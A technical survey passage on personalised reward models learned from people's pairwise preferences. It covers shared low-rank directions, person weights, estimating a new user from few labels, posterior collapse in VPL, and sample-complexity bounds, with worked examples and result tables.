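Calling one direction in a fitted model "formality" and another "length" is generally unjustified, because different directions can give the same predictions. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves the product V w_u, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Statisticians say that the individual directions are not identified. With K = 8, this makes 64 of the 41,000 numbers redundant.

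In Ruth and Omar's example, A beats B by 0.8 and 0.4 on the original directions. If we replace these directions with their sum and their difference, A beats B by 1.2 and 0.4. Ruth's weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and Omar's become −0.25 and −0.75. The difference in reward between A and B is still 1.0 for Ruth and −0.6 for Omar. Their choices therefore fit both descriptions equally well, even though they disagree about one original direction and agree exactly about the other, but disagree about both new directions.

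Similarity between people's weights is just as unreliable. If we make the first direction ten times longer and divide everyone's first weight by ten, no prediction changes, but the dot product of Ruth's and Omar's weights goes from −0.75 to +0.24. So the effect of a single fitting step on other people also depends on the scale the program starts from. It is safer to compare two people's full reward vectors, V w_u, or their predicted choices.

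Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 reduces this freedom but doesn't always remove it. If everyone's ideal length lies between 200 and 400 words, prototypes at 200 and 400 will fit, and so will prototypes at 100 and 500. Someone who wants 200 words has all their weight on the 200-word prototype in the first model, but in the second they have a weight of 0.75 on the 100-word prototype and 0.25 on the 500-word one.

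Researchers can still name directions if they first adopt a rule for choosing among the equivalent sets. Shenfeld and colleagues used principal components, which order the directions by how much variation each explains, and asked GPT-4 to describe the answers at the two ends of each direction. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These resemble the traits the researchers had given their 84 simulated labellers, two to each, so the method can recover a known structure.

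Naming the directions is less reliable in real data. Eldagla and colleagues defined concepts such as fluency by having a language model write contrasting examples and measuring the difference between their embeddings. They did this for six concepts, giving two language models the same instructions. For creativity, the two directions nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, so the directions were partly opposed. A name for a direction may therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

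### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't give Omar a weight of −1. If one direction rewards long answers, a person's weight on it can be large or zero, but it can't represent a dislike of long answers. When K = 1, every person's single weight must equal 1, so LoRe becomes a pooled model.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated labellers who liked some qualities and disliked others. With one direction, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, no better than guessing, while their own model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. With two directions, LoRe also reached 89%, because it could use one direction for a taste and the other for its opposite. Their model needed only one direction to reach 89%, which suggests that these simulated people differed mainly along one line, the case that most favours negative weights.

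The restriction matters less at higher ranks. Any reward that K directions with signed weights can express, up to a chosen maximum size, is also a weighted average of the same K + 1 suitably long directions. Nine directions with non-negative weights are therefore enough to replace eight with signed weights.

The larger problem is that separate directions can prevent one group's labels from informing another's. Suppose LoRe learns "likes long answers" and "likes short answers" as two directions, and each person puts all their weight on one of them. The dot product of the two groups' weights is zero, so neither group's labels help to shape the other's direction. If only a tenth of labellers like short answers, that direction is learned from a tenth of the data. With a single direction that allows positive or negative weights, everyone's labels help to estimate it, and the smaller group benefits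 from the larger group's labels. This assumes that the two groups have exactly opposite preferences. If people who like short answers also want more bullet points, while people who like long answers have no view on them, separate directions may fit better.

Non-negative weights are safer in one respect, because a few hasty labels can't push someone beyond the range of the shared functions. With signed weights and K = 1, a person with a negative weight has every prediction reversed. Eldagla and colleagues saw this in 13 of 1,000 fits to Community Alignment labellers, too few to affect overall accuracy. Some of the 13 may have had opposite tastes, while others may have been given negative weights because of noise.

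### Choosing K and the penalties

A larger K lets the model represent more kinds of disagreement, but each person's few labels then have to determine more weights. Researchers usually choose K by cross-validation, fitting the model with several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels left out of the fitting. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 this way.

No number of directions or prototypes is right in general. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six directions when each new person gave 40 labels. The singular values of their table, which show how much each further pattern contributes, levelled off at about the same point, so they suggest using these values as a shortcut for choosing the number of directions. But language models supplied the extra PRISM labels in this experiment, so the result may reflect how language models imitate people more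 than how many directions real people need. Chen and colleagues found that one prototype was enough to beat earlier models on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images. They suggest that when people label according to strict instructions, their labels reflect the instructions more than their own preferences.

Li and colleagues tested shared banks of size K = 10 and K = 100 on PRISM. GPT-4o judged each method's answers for 20 people against those of a pooled model. The K = 100 bank won or tied on 50 of 76 answers, the K = 10 bank on 47, and individual offsets with no bank on 49. The paper concludes that the shared bank performs best, but a one-answer lead over individual offsets is too small to support that.

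#### When the model memorises

When K is large, a shared model can reproduce its training labels without predicting new ones, just as separate models can. Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe to their 200 Community Alignment labellers, using about 60% of the data for training. If the median of 225 pairs each is typical, that is roughly 27,000 training pairs. A model with K = 1 has about 4,300 numbers to fit, and one with K = 8 has about 34,400, more than there are pairs. With K at five or above, LoRe got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only 61% of new ones. The pretrained reward model, with no further fitting, scored 64% on new pairs, and LoRe with K = 1 nearly matched it.

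The problem is worse with PRISM. Bose and colleagues trained on about 2,500 comparisons from 643 of its participants, an average of 3.84 each. Even a single direction has 4,096 numbers, enough to memorise all of those comparisons.

A small K is not the only protection. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalise large rewards. They split each person's weights into a population average, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ_u, and add this to the quantity the fit minimises:

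λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over people of ‖V δ_u‖²)

A large λ_δ pulls each person's estimate towards the population average unless their labels give strong evidence for a difference, an effect called shrinkage. With these penalties, the model predicted 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of new pairs correctly, with almost no change between K = 1 and K = 20. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRe, which ran without any penalty. This follows LoRe's published objective, but cross-validation would have favoured a low K.

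*Personalize at Test Time* makes the same split into common and personal weights, and recommends it particularly when each person has given only a few comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the size of the personal weights. In principle, shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions to match can lower this penalty without changing the product of the two. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the product, so this rescaling doesn't lower their penalty.

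Penalties don't measure how certain the resulting weights are. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises LoRe and PReF for representing each person by a single best estimate of their weights. This criticism is only partly fair to PReF, which calculates the uncertainty in a new person's weights to choose the next question.

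The choice of penalties can be fragile. Eldagla and colleagues used 33 training runs to set theirs, all at K = 8, and kept the same values at every rank. Changing the random starting point moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while changing the penalties typically moved it by only 0.1, so they had to start every run from identical values to compare penalties. The λ_δ they report using, 10, was the largest in their initial search, so there was no sign in the validation data that larger personal differences helped.

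Choosing K by average accuracy also works against rare preferences, such as those of the four labellers in a thousand who care about scripture. Even if adding a direction for them raised prediction accuracy for them from 50% to 100%, average accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than it varies between random starting points.

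## How is a new person placed in the model from a handful of answers?

Training produces person weights only for the labellers in the training data, so the program has to estimate a new person's weights from a few fresh comparisons. It can fit the weights directly, use a second network that has learned to estimate them, or give the person's choices to the model as examples. After five or ten answers, the result still depends heavily on what the program assumes about people in general.

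### Fitting only the person weights

The simplest method freezes the shared directions and fits nothing but the new person's weights. In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues look for the weights w that maximise

Σ ln P(the person's choice | w) − (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over the person's comparisons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The penalty is needed to keep the model from becoming certain about a person after a few unanimous choices. Suppose length is the only direction, each pair of answers differs by 1 along it, and someone picks the longer answer all five times. Without a penalty, the best-fitting weight is infinite, because a larger weight always makes the five choices more probable, and the predicted probability of picking the longer answer a sixth time is 1. With λ = 1, the weight is 1.18 and the probability is 0.76. If the person had picked the shorter answer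 once, the weight would be 0.68 and the probability 0.66.

PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which describes a person with no preferences. Before a new person's first answer, PReF therefore gives both answers in every pair an equal chance of being preferred, although a pooled reward model can already predict which answers most people like. This may partly explain why PReF did worse than a pooled model on new labellers in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. On the most diverse set of PersonalLLM's simulated labellers, PReF correctly predicted 81.1% of new labellers' choices, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. For labellers it had trained on, PReF predicted 94.4%.

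### Estimating the position with an encoder

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, trains a network called an encoder to do the placing. The encoder takes a few comparisons from one person and outputs a Gaussian distribution over that person's position, z, a list of numbers that plays the part of the person weights. A second network, the decoder, combines z with an answer's embedding and outputs a reward. Training maximises this quantity, averaged over people:

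E[ln P(choice | z)] − γ KL(q(z | D) ‖ N(0, I))

Here D is the person's set of labelled comparisons and q(z | D) is the encoder's distribution.

- The first term is the log probability that the decoder gives to the person's choices, averaged over positions drawn from q. It is higher when the positions help to predict what this person chose.
- The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from a standard Gaussian, which is the same for everyone. For one coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2. This is zero only when m = 0 and s = 1, so the penalty grows as the encoder moves a person away from the centre or becomes more certain of the position.
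- The constant γ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger γ means more shrinkage.

To give the encoder varied training examples, Poddar and colleagues found it essential on larger datasets to repeat each comparison four or eight times, each time alongside a different selection of the same person's other choices. Once trained, the encoder can place a new person in a single pass, with no further fitting.

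VPL's encoder may benefit less from extra answers than PReF's direct fitting does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both methods on their simulated labellers, measuring how often a personalised response beat an unpersonalised one. VPL won 78% of the time after five answers, 80% after ten and 80% after twenty. PReF won 77%, 83% and 85%. The comparison comes from PReF's own developers, but they gave each method the same number of tuning runs.

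### Using the answers as examples, or learning where to start

In group preference optimisation (GPO), as Poddar and colleagues describe it, a model is given a few examples of a group's choices and predicts that group's choices among fixed answers to other questions. The examples stay in the input rather than being summarised in a separate step, so no detail is lost, but the input grows with every answer. GPO was also built for groups and short lists of options, whereas a reward model has to score free text for one person.

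*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compared putting a person's answers directly into the prompt with compressing them into a position. It used about 130 answers from each of 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. In one condition, all of a person's answers went into the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the other, a VPL-style encoder reduced the answers to 32 numbers, which another network used to adjust the same model's internal activity. The encoder version correctly predicted 2.6 percentage points more of the respondents' other answers. Its advantage came mostly from questions on which people largely agree, and on contested questions it led by only 0.3 points, effectively a tie. The Llama model wasn't trained to learn from such examples, so this isn't a test of GPO itself.

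*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) places meta reward modelling (MRM) among methods that learn a good starting point for fitting. These methods generally take one training labeller at a time, run a few fitting steps on some of that person's comparisons and test the result on other comparisons from the same person. They then adjust the shared starting point to improve the test result. Fitting for a new person starts from that point and needs only a few steps.

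A few small steps can't move a person's weight far from its starting point, so the starting point acts much like a target for shrinkage. Suppose most people like longer answers, so the starting weight is 1 and the penalty applies to the distance from 1. Someone who picks the longer answer all five times gets a weight of 1.74 and a predicted probability of 0.85 of picking the longer answer again. Someone who picks the shorter answer all five times gets a weight of −0.68 and a predicted probability of only 0.66 of picking the shorter answer again. With shrinkage towards zero, both probabilities would be 0.76. A good starting point helps typical people most, and people with uncommon tastes need more answers to overcome it.

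### When the model ignores the person

VPL can fail without any obvious error. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives everyone the same distribution and the decoder does not use it, which leaves a pooled reward model. This problem was already known in other models with the same structure, but Kim and Kim (2026) believe they were the first to report it in preference learning, in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

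Sparse labels make collapse more likely because a position has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. Placing someone at m = 1 with s = 0.5 on one coordinate incurs a penalty of 0.82. If knowing the position raises the probability of each choice from 0.5 to 0.6, each comparison adds 0.18 to the log-likelihood. With γ = 1 and the gains summed over a person's comparisons, the total gain exceeds the penalty only from the fifth comparison onwards.

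A strong decoder makes the problem worse. It receives the full embedding of each answer and can predict many choices from qualities that nearly everyone likes. Early in training, the encoder's output is mostly noise, so the decoder can improve faster without using it. Once the decoder stops using that output, nothing counteracts the penalty, and the encoder's distribution drifts to the standard Gaussian for everyone.

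Reducing γ does not reliably prevent collapse, so the size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and two types of simulated labeller, VPL collapsed at γ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ but not at ten times that value. With four types, it collapsed at all three values that Kim and Kim tried.

To detect collapse, Kim and Kim count active units, the coordinates whose estimated mean varies noticeably from person to person. If there are none, the model has collapsed. They also replace a person's position with random noise, which does not change a collapsed model's predictions. A third check is to reverse all of a person's choices and see whether the encoder's output changes.

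A model can have active units without having learned anything useful about people, so its accuracy still needs to be compared with a pooled model's. With two types of labeller and an 8-billion-parameter model, 91% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 62.7%, against 62.6% for the pooled model.

#### Making the estimate flip

In a VPL run that hadn't collapsed, Kim and Kim noticed that reversing a person's choices reversed the sign of the estimated mean and left the spread unchanged. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. For each labeller it invents an opposite who makes every choice the other way, and adds this penalty:

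½(1 + cos(m, m′)) + (η/2)(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here m and m′ are the means for the real person and the invented one, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances. The first part is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The second part, weighted by η, penalises any change in the pattern of uncertainty.

SPL also reshapes the Gaussian into a more irregular distribution. It shifts the Gaussian using the information that reverses when the choices are reversed, and stretches it using the information that stays the same. Its decoder then uses the person's position to rescale the answer's embedding.

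PReF has the mirror property automatically, since negating someone's weights reverses every predicted preference. VPL's decoder doesn't have this structure, so it must learn the property. But if everyone prefers coherent answers to gibberish, their invented opposites all prefer gibberish, and the encoder has to represent people who don't exist.

Kim and Kim tested SPL on simulated labellers with at most eight comparisons each. In the Pets dataset, two types of labeller agree about birds and rabbits but disagree about cats and dogs. In the other datasets, each labeller follows GPT-4's scores for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives held-out accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model.

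| Reward model | Pets | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

SPL did not collapse at any of the three values of γ. Its five-point gain with four types is substantial but shrinks when labels are scarcest. With two to four comparisons per person and the smaller Llama model, SPL reached 58.1%, while VPL and the pooled model both reached 56.9%. With up to eight comparisons per person, the smaller model had reached 61.6%.

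In the larger model, adding only the flipping penalty to VPL did not prevent collapse, leaving no active units and an accuracy of 57.2%. The other two components reached 62.1% without the penalty and 62.2% with it. The penalty mattered more in the smaller model, where it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.6%. The component that reshapes the distribution also uses the reversed choices, so flipping may help even where the penalty adds little.

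### What five labels leave undecided

A single estimate from five labels can look far more informative than it is. Someone with no preference about length has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same way, longer or shorter, at least four times out of five. With λ = 1, choosing the longer answer four times out of five gave a weight of 0.68. If the penalty represents a Gaussian prior over people's weights, the standard deviation around that estimate is about 0.69, so there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the true weight is negative.

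The error matters most when two answers differ a lot. For a pair that differs by 3 in length, the single estimate gives a probability of 0.89 that the person prefers the longer answer. Averaging over all the weights that remain plausible gives about 0.78.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* proposes variational reward factorisation (VRF), which tries to account for this uncertainty in the reward. An encoder turns each of the person's comparisons into a Gaussian, and the program combines these into one distribution for the person, counting the more certain ones more heavily. Each shared direction also has a Gaussian, and the directions closest to the person's distribution get the most weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe.

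If the two answers differ by d_k along direction k, VRF calculates a mean and a variance:

μ = Σ w_k d_k and v = Σ w_k(d_k − μ)²

The model then predicts the choice with probability σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose someone has equal weights on two directions, and answer A is better by 3 on one and worse by 1 on the other. Then μ = 1 and v = 4, and the probability of choosing A is 0.65, compared with 0.73 if v were zero. If all the weight is on one direction, v is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

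The quantity v measures disagreement among the directions a person combines, not a shortage of labels. Someone whose thousand comparisons establish an even mixture gets the same v as someone with even weights after one comparison. The spread of the person's own distribution affects the weights only through its distance from each direction's spread. If all the directions had equal spreads, that part of the distance would be the same for each and cancel out.

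VRF nevertheless did well in the experiments. The table shows held-out accuracy for people absent from the training data.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, most diverse | Reddit TL;DR, 150 labels per training labeller | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

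VRF beats the pooled model by 4.6 points on PersonalLLM, where the labellers are simulated, and by between one and two points on the other two datasets, where they are real people. VPL scores below the pooled model on all three. With a single comparison from each new PRISM participant, VRF scores 1.9 points higher than PAL, the next best method.

Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies on PRISM, with an average gap of 2.7 points, against 8.4 for the pooled model. On TL;DR with 150 labels each, its gap was slightly larger than the pooled model's. Neither comparison isolates the benefit of representing uncertainty, because the pooled model also lacks any personalisation. A more direct test replaced the uncertainty-adjusted formula with the ordinary one during training. Overall accuracy on PRISM, averaged over old and new people, fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below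 the pooled model's 60.1%. Either the adjustment itself improves accuracy, or the researchers had tuned the rest of the model around it.

An encoder is also much faster. VRF estimates a person's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit them take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The difference is negligible for one person, but for a million people VRF would take 10 minutes and the other methods 23 to 32 hours.

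### Choosing the next question

If the program knows which weights are uncertain, it can choose questions that would narrow them. Shenfeld and colleagues keep track of this with a matrix:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d lists the differences between two answers along the shared directions, p is the predicted probability that the person chooses the first answer, and the sum runs over the comparisons so far. The inverse of H approximates the variance of the weights. PReF looks for the d with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, where the predicted outcome is most uncertain, and generates two answers that differ by that d.

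Suppose the directions are length and formality, λ = 1, and someone has made four near-even choices between answers that differ by 1 in length and not at all in formality. The variance is now 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5 for the length weight and still 1 for the formality weight. A fifth question about length would reduce the length variance from 0.5 to 0.44, while a question about formality would reduce the formality variance from 1 to 0.8. The program asks about formality because that reduction is larger.

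With simulated labellers, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues choose a whole set of questions at once, picking the set whose answers should give the most information about z. In their simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

#### A test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on real people, using directions learned from simulated labellers. Each of 28 volunteers saw 30 prompts, each with two answers, and picked the better answer. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the last 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised with those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the task had changed. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Shenfeld and colleagues write in their abstract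 that PReF needs only 10 responses, but they used 15 to get this result.

The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so it probably treats each volunteer as one observation. If it does, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with about 12 from chance alone, so some volunteers probably gained a lot and others little or nothing.

The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. If most people like longer answers than GPT-4o gives by default, rewriting everyone's answers to be longer would win too. Giving some volunteers an answer personalised for somebody else would have separated the two effects.

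#### Knowing when to stop

Xu and colleagues include that kind of control in VISTA, which also sets the number of survey questions automatically. VISTA selects the question whose answer should be most informative about the answers being predicted, rather than the one that most reduces uncertainty about z in general. It stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's.

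On the World Values Survey, VISTA asked an average of 8.1 of 131 questions before stopping and achieved 93.5% of the accuracy gain from asking them all. A single question provided 43.5% of the gain. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on one scale, achieved at most 42.2% under its own stopping rules. The gap between 93.5% and 42.2% amounts to 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, so if both are shares of the same total gain, that total is only about 3 points.

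The results were weaker on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. VISTA used about a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from the adaptive test's result. Steering the language model with personal profiles improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 points where respondents held the majority view. The researchers note that people's stated values often predict their behaviour poorly. Survey answers may be an equally poor guide to which chatbot answers someone prefers.

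### Learning from one person after another

All these methods assume a company has already collected labels from many people. Puech and colleagues study a system that starts with none. Students arrive one at a time, and each asks a mathematics tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one.

CODuel fits a mixture of Gaussians to the preferences of students who have finished, and uses it as the starting belief about each new student. The score is the share of avoidable loss removed, where picking styles at random scores 0. Every pair shown counts towards the score, so asking a question only for information can lower it. On three sets of 350 students, CODuel scored 48, 44 and 46, while a version that learned about each student from scratch scored 30, 27 and 28.

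A starting belief can also do harm. Two methods that learned only the average student's preferences both scored 23 on the first set, worse than starting from scratch. CODuel did about as well with one Gaussian as with several, provided it learned how widely students vary around the average. CODuel limits the risk of harm by using the shared belief only while that belief predicts earlier students' choices better than separate learning does. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, avoidable loss without this safeguard was 13% higher than when learning from scratch.

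In CODuel, choosing pairs for what they would reveal reduced avoidable loss by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant. PReF can generate whatever pair would be most informative and uses its first questions only for learning, whereas CODuel has six fixed styles and must satisfy students from the start.

A language model played all the students. Two of the researchers checked 204 of its choices against their own judgement of what the described student would prefer. The model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

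## How many labels are needed, and how should they be spread over people?

A shared preference model has two sets of unknowns, which depend on different labels. The K shared directions contain d numbers each, where d is the length of the embedding, and everybody's labels help to set them. A person's K weights depend on that person's labels alone. The errors add up to roughly

dK/N + K/n

where N is the number of labels from everybody and n is the number from the person in question. Each term is a number of unknowns divided by the number of labels that inform them.

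### A worked example

Suppose d = 100, K = 5, and 2,500 people each give 20 labels, so N = 50,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the shared part of the error is 100 × 5 / 50,000 = 0.01 and the personal part is 5/20 = 0.25. A model fitted to one person's labels alone has 100 unknowns and 20 labels, so its error is 100/20 = 5.

Error here means the average squared difference between predicted and true rewards, in units of the noise in one label. If true rewards vary about as much as the noise, predicting the same reward for every answer gives an error of about 1, so an error of 5 is worse than that constant prediction. A penalty on large weights would prevent such a large error in a separate model, but it wouldn't supply the missing information.

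Doubling the number of people lowers the total from 0.26 to 0.255, while collecting another 20 labels from the same person instead lowers it to 0.135. The personal part would still be 0.25 even with infinitely many other people, so recruiting more people soon stops helping someone already in the data.

How soon that happens depends on d. If everyone gives the same number of labels, the ratio of the shared part to the personal part is d divided by the number of people, whatever K and n are. With 2,500 people and d = 100, that ratio is 0.04. But Eldagla and colleagues' experiments use embeddings with d = 4,096, which would make the shared part 2.7 times the personal part for PRISM's 1,500 labellers and 1.1 times for Community Alignment's 3,603. By this count, more people would still help in both datasets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and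 Sun, 2026) lists embedding lengths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

The count is probably too high, because embeddings may vary mostly along a few dimensions. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves one bound that depends on the total variance of the inputs instead of how many dimensions they have.

### Where the formula comes from

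Du and colleagues also prove the two-part formula itself, for a new person whose weights the program fits after learning the directions from others. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, studied the same problem at the same time and also proved lower limits on how many labels any method needs to learn the directions. Du and colleagues assume that:

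- each label is a number, equal to a weighted sum of K linear features plus Gaussian noise
- the training people's inputs vary in every way that the new person's inputs do
- the training people's weights cover all K directions about evenly
- each training person has given well over d labels, and the new person well over K.

Preference labels are choices rather than numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a linear reward to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between embeddings, so the unknowns are the same as with numerical labels. But a choice carries less information than a number, so the constants in the number of labels needed are larger.

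The last assumption is a bigger problem, because 20 labels per person is far fewer than 100. However, *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gets the same count for yes-or-no labels without that assumption or any assumption about the inputs, and it allows noisy labels. Bringing the average error rate within ε of the best possible takes about (dK/U + K)/ε² labels from each of U people, provided U is larger than K. Solving for ε gives about √(dK/N + K/n), the square root of the earlier sum. Up to constants, no method can do better in the worst case. With K people or fewer, sharing brings no benefit, because K directions are then enough to give everyone a separate model.

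The square root means that halving the error takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. It doesn't change which labels are most useful.

The same expression appears in *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022), which studies comparisons and ideal points. People share a metric, a rule for how much each difference between two items counts, but each has their own ideal. With 100 features, an unrestricted metric has 5,050 unknowns and each ideal has 100. One person alone would have to give at least 5,150 answers, even if each answer reported exactly how much closer one item was. With 2,500 people, the minimum is about 102 answers each, only about two more than the ideal alone requires. If the metric has only K dimensions, the number of answers needed per person falls to order K. The proof of this last result needs order d² people, where d is the number of features, or about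 10,000 people here, though Canal and colleagues believe that order d would be enough.

### PAL's bounds for old and new people

Chen and colleagues extend this analysis to PAL-A with a linear map. They leave the metric unrestricted and make each ideal a mixture of K prototypes. For people in the training data, the excess error is at most of order

√((d² + dK + KU) / N)

The proof assumes that the two answers in each comparison are independent random points on a sphere, and that K is smaller than both d and U. Once U is of order d², the bound simplifies to √(K/n), so each person needs on the order of K labels. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the order of d labels in Canal and colleagues' work, but that figure is for the unrestricted version.

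In the example, the expression under the root is 0.46. The shared part accounts for 0.21 of this, up from 0.01, because the metric now has about d² unknowns. Under PAL's guarantee, it therefore takes many more people than the simple formula suggests before the shared part becomes negligible.

For a new person, the bound is

√((d² + dK²) / U) + √(K/n)

The first term shrinks only as the number of people grows, so collecting more labels from the same people doesn't reduce it. With 2,500 people it is 2.2, but the loss in this analysis can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 1.25 million people.

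Du and colleagues' shared term does fall with every label, because the two proofs make different assumptions about who is in the sample. Chen and colleagues assume only that labellers and new people are drawn at random from one population. Du and colleagues cite a counterexample by Maurer and others in which, under that assumption alone, no number of labels per person can make up for having too few people. More labels from the same people can't reveal a preference that none of them holds. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the sample already covers every direction, but a developer doesn't know whether it covers a rare preference.

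PAL can do much better than its bound in an easy case. Chen and colleagues tested it on Li and colleagues' altered TL;DR data, where people differ only in whether they want longer or shorter summaries. With ten comparisons from each new person, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, against 92.8% for people in the training data. This case is easy because PAL used two prototypes with weights that add up to 1, so it had only one number to learn about each person.

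### How few labels per person can be enough?

If each person gives too few labels, other people's labels may not help at all. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if people's ideals can lie anywhere and each person makes d comparisons or fewer, even infinitely many people reveal nothing about the shared metric. This holds for almost any set of items, even if people report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than the other.

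To see why, suppose answers differ only in length and each person compares one pair. Under any metric, some ideal length would produce whatever a person reports. Each additional person adds a report but also another unknown ideal length, so the metric stays undetermined.

The theorem doesn't rule out PAL, because a mixture of K prototypes has only K − 1 free numbers. Any labels a person gives beyond that number can help estimate the shared part. Wang and colleagues propose a different approach for items that fall into groups whose members vary in only r ways. Each person then needs r + 1 exact measurements within a group, and the method assembles the full metric from the groups. In simulations with ten features and 80 groups that each varied in one way, two noisy comparisons per person were enough for good results. It is unclear whether chatbot answers fall into such groups.

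Aliakbarpour and colleagues find that when labels contain no mistakes, the minimum needed to learn the directions is K + 2 labels per person, or seven when K = 5. Any K + 1 labels in general position fit every set of directions perfectly, so they give no information about which set is right. With K + 2, the wrong directions sometimes make a person's labels contradictory, and the method picks the directions that produce the fewest contradictions.

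However, the theorem's guarantee requires on the order of dK²(ln(1/ε)/ε)^(K+2) people. For d = 100, K = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about nine trillion before constants. The figure is an upper bound and may be very loose, but it is too large to plan a dataset around. The theorem also assumes error-free labels, and people make mistakes. For noisy labels, the guarantee requires about K ln(1/ε)/ε² labels per person, or about 1,150 in this example, although the number of people can then be as low as order d. Even when the right directions are already known, fitting a new person to that accuracy takes about K/ε² = 500 labels.

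### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 50,000 labels in total. The table applies the simple formula with d = 100 and K = 5. The last column gives the expected number of recruits from a group that makes up four in every thousand people, such as the scripture readers in the earlier example.

| People | Labels each | Shared part | Personal part | Expected recruits from the small group |
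|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The shared part is the same in every row because it depends only on the total. If the system will serve only the people who supply the labels, then under the formula it is better to have a few people give many labels each. In a public system, new users supply their own labels, so the training labellers' own weights matter much less. It then makes more sense to recruit many people, because a larger group is more likely to include the preferences that later users will have. With 100 random recruits, there is a 67% chance that none of them belongs to the small group.

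Labels can be spread too thinly across people. A person with only five labels has as many unknown weights as labels, so those labels provide little information about the directions. A few times K labels per person seems a reasonable minimum, but the theorems don't determine the exact multiple because they leave out the constants.

The mean number of labels per person can also be misleading when some people give far more labels than others. If half the people give 5 labels and half give 35, the mean is still 20, but the average personal part is 0.57, instead of 0.25 when everyone gives 20. The extra labels from the half who gave more don't make up for the shortage in the other half.

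Weighting everyone equally, as Bose and colleagues do, reduces the effective number of labels for the shared part. In the earlier case of one person with 200 labels and nine with 20 each, the standard formula for weighted samples gives an effective size of about 220 labels, rather than 380, for estimating something all ten people share. That loss may be acceptable because equal weighting keeps one person from dominating the directions.

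The choice of pairs also matters. For a single reward, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes two quantities that determine how many labels are needed to rank answers correctly. The first is the margin, or the gap between two answers' true scores, because a larger gap tolerates a larger estimation error. The second is how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another, so labels on isolated pairs help less than the same number of labels on well-connected ones.

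### A direction that few people use

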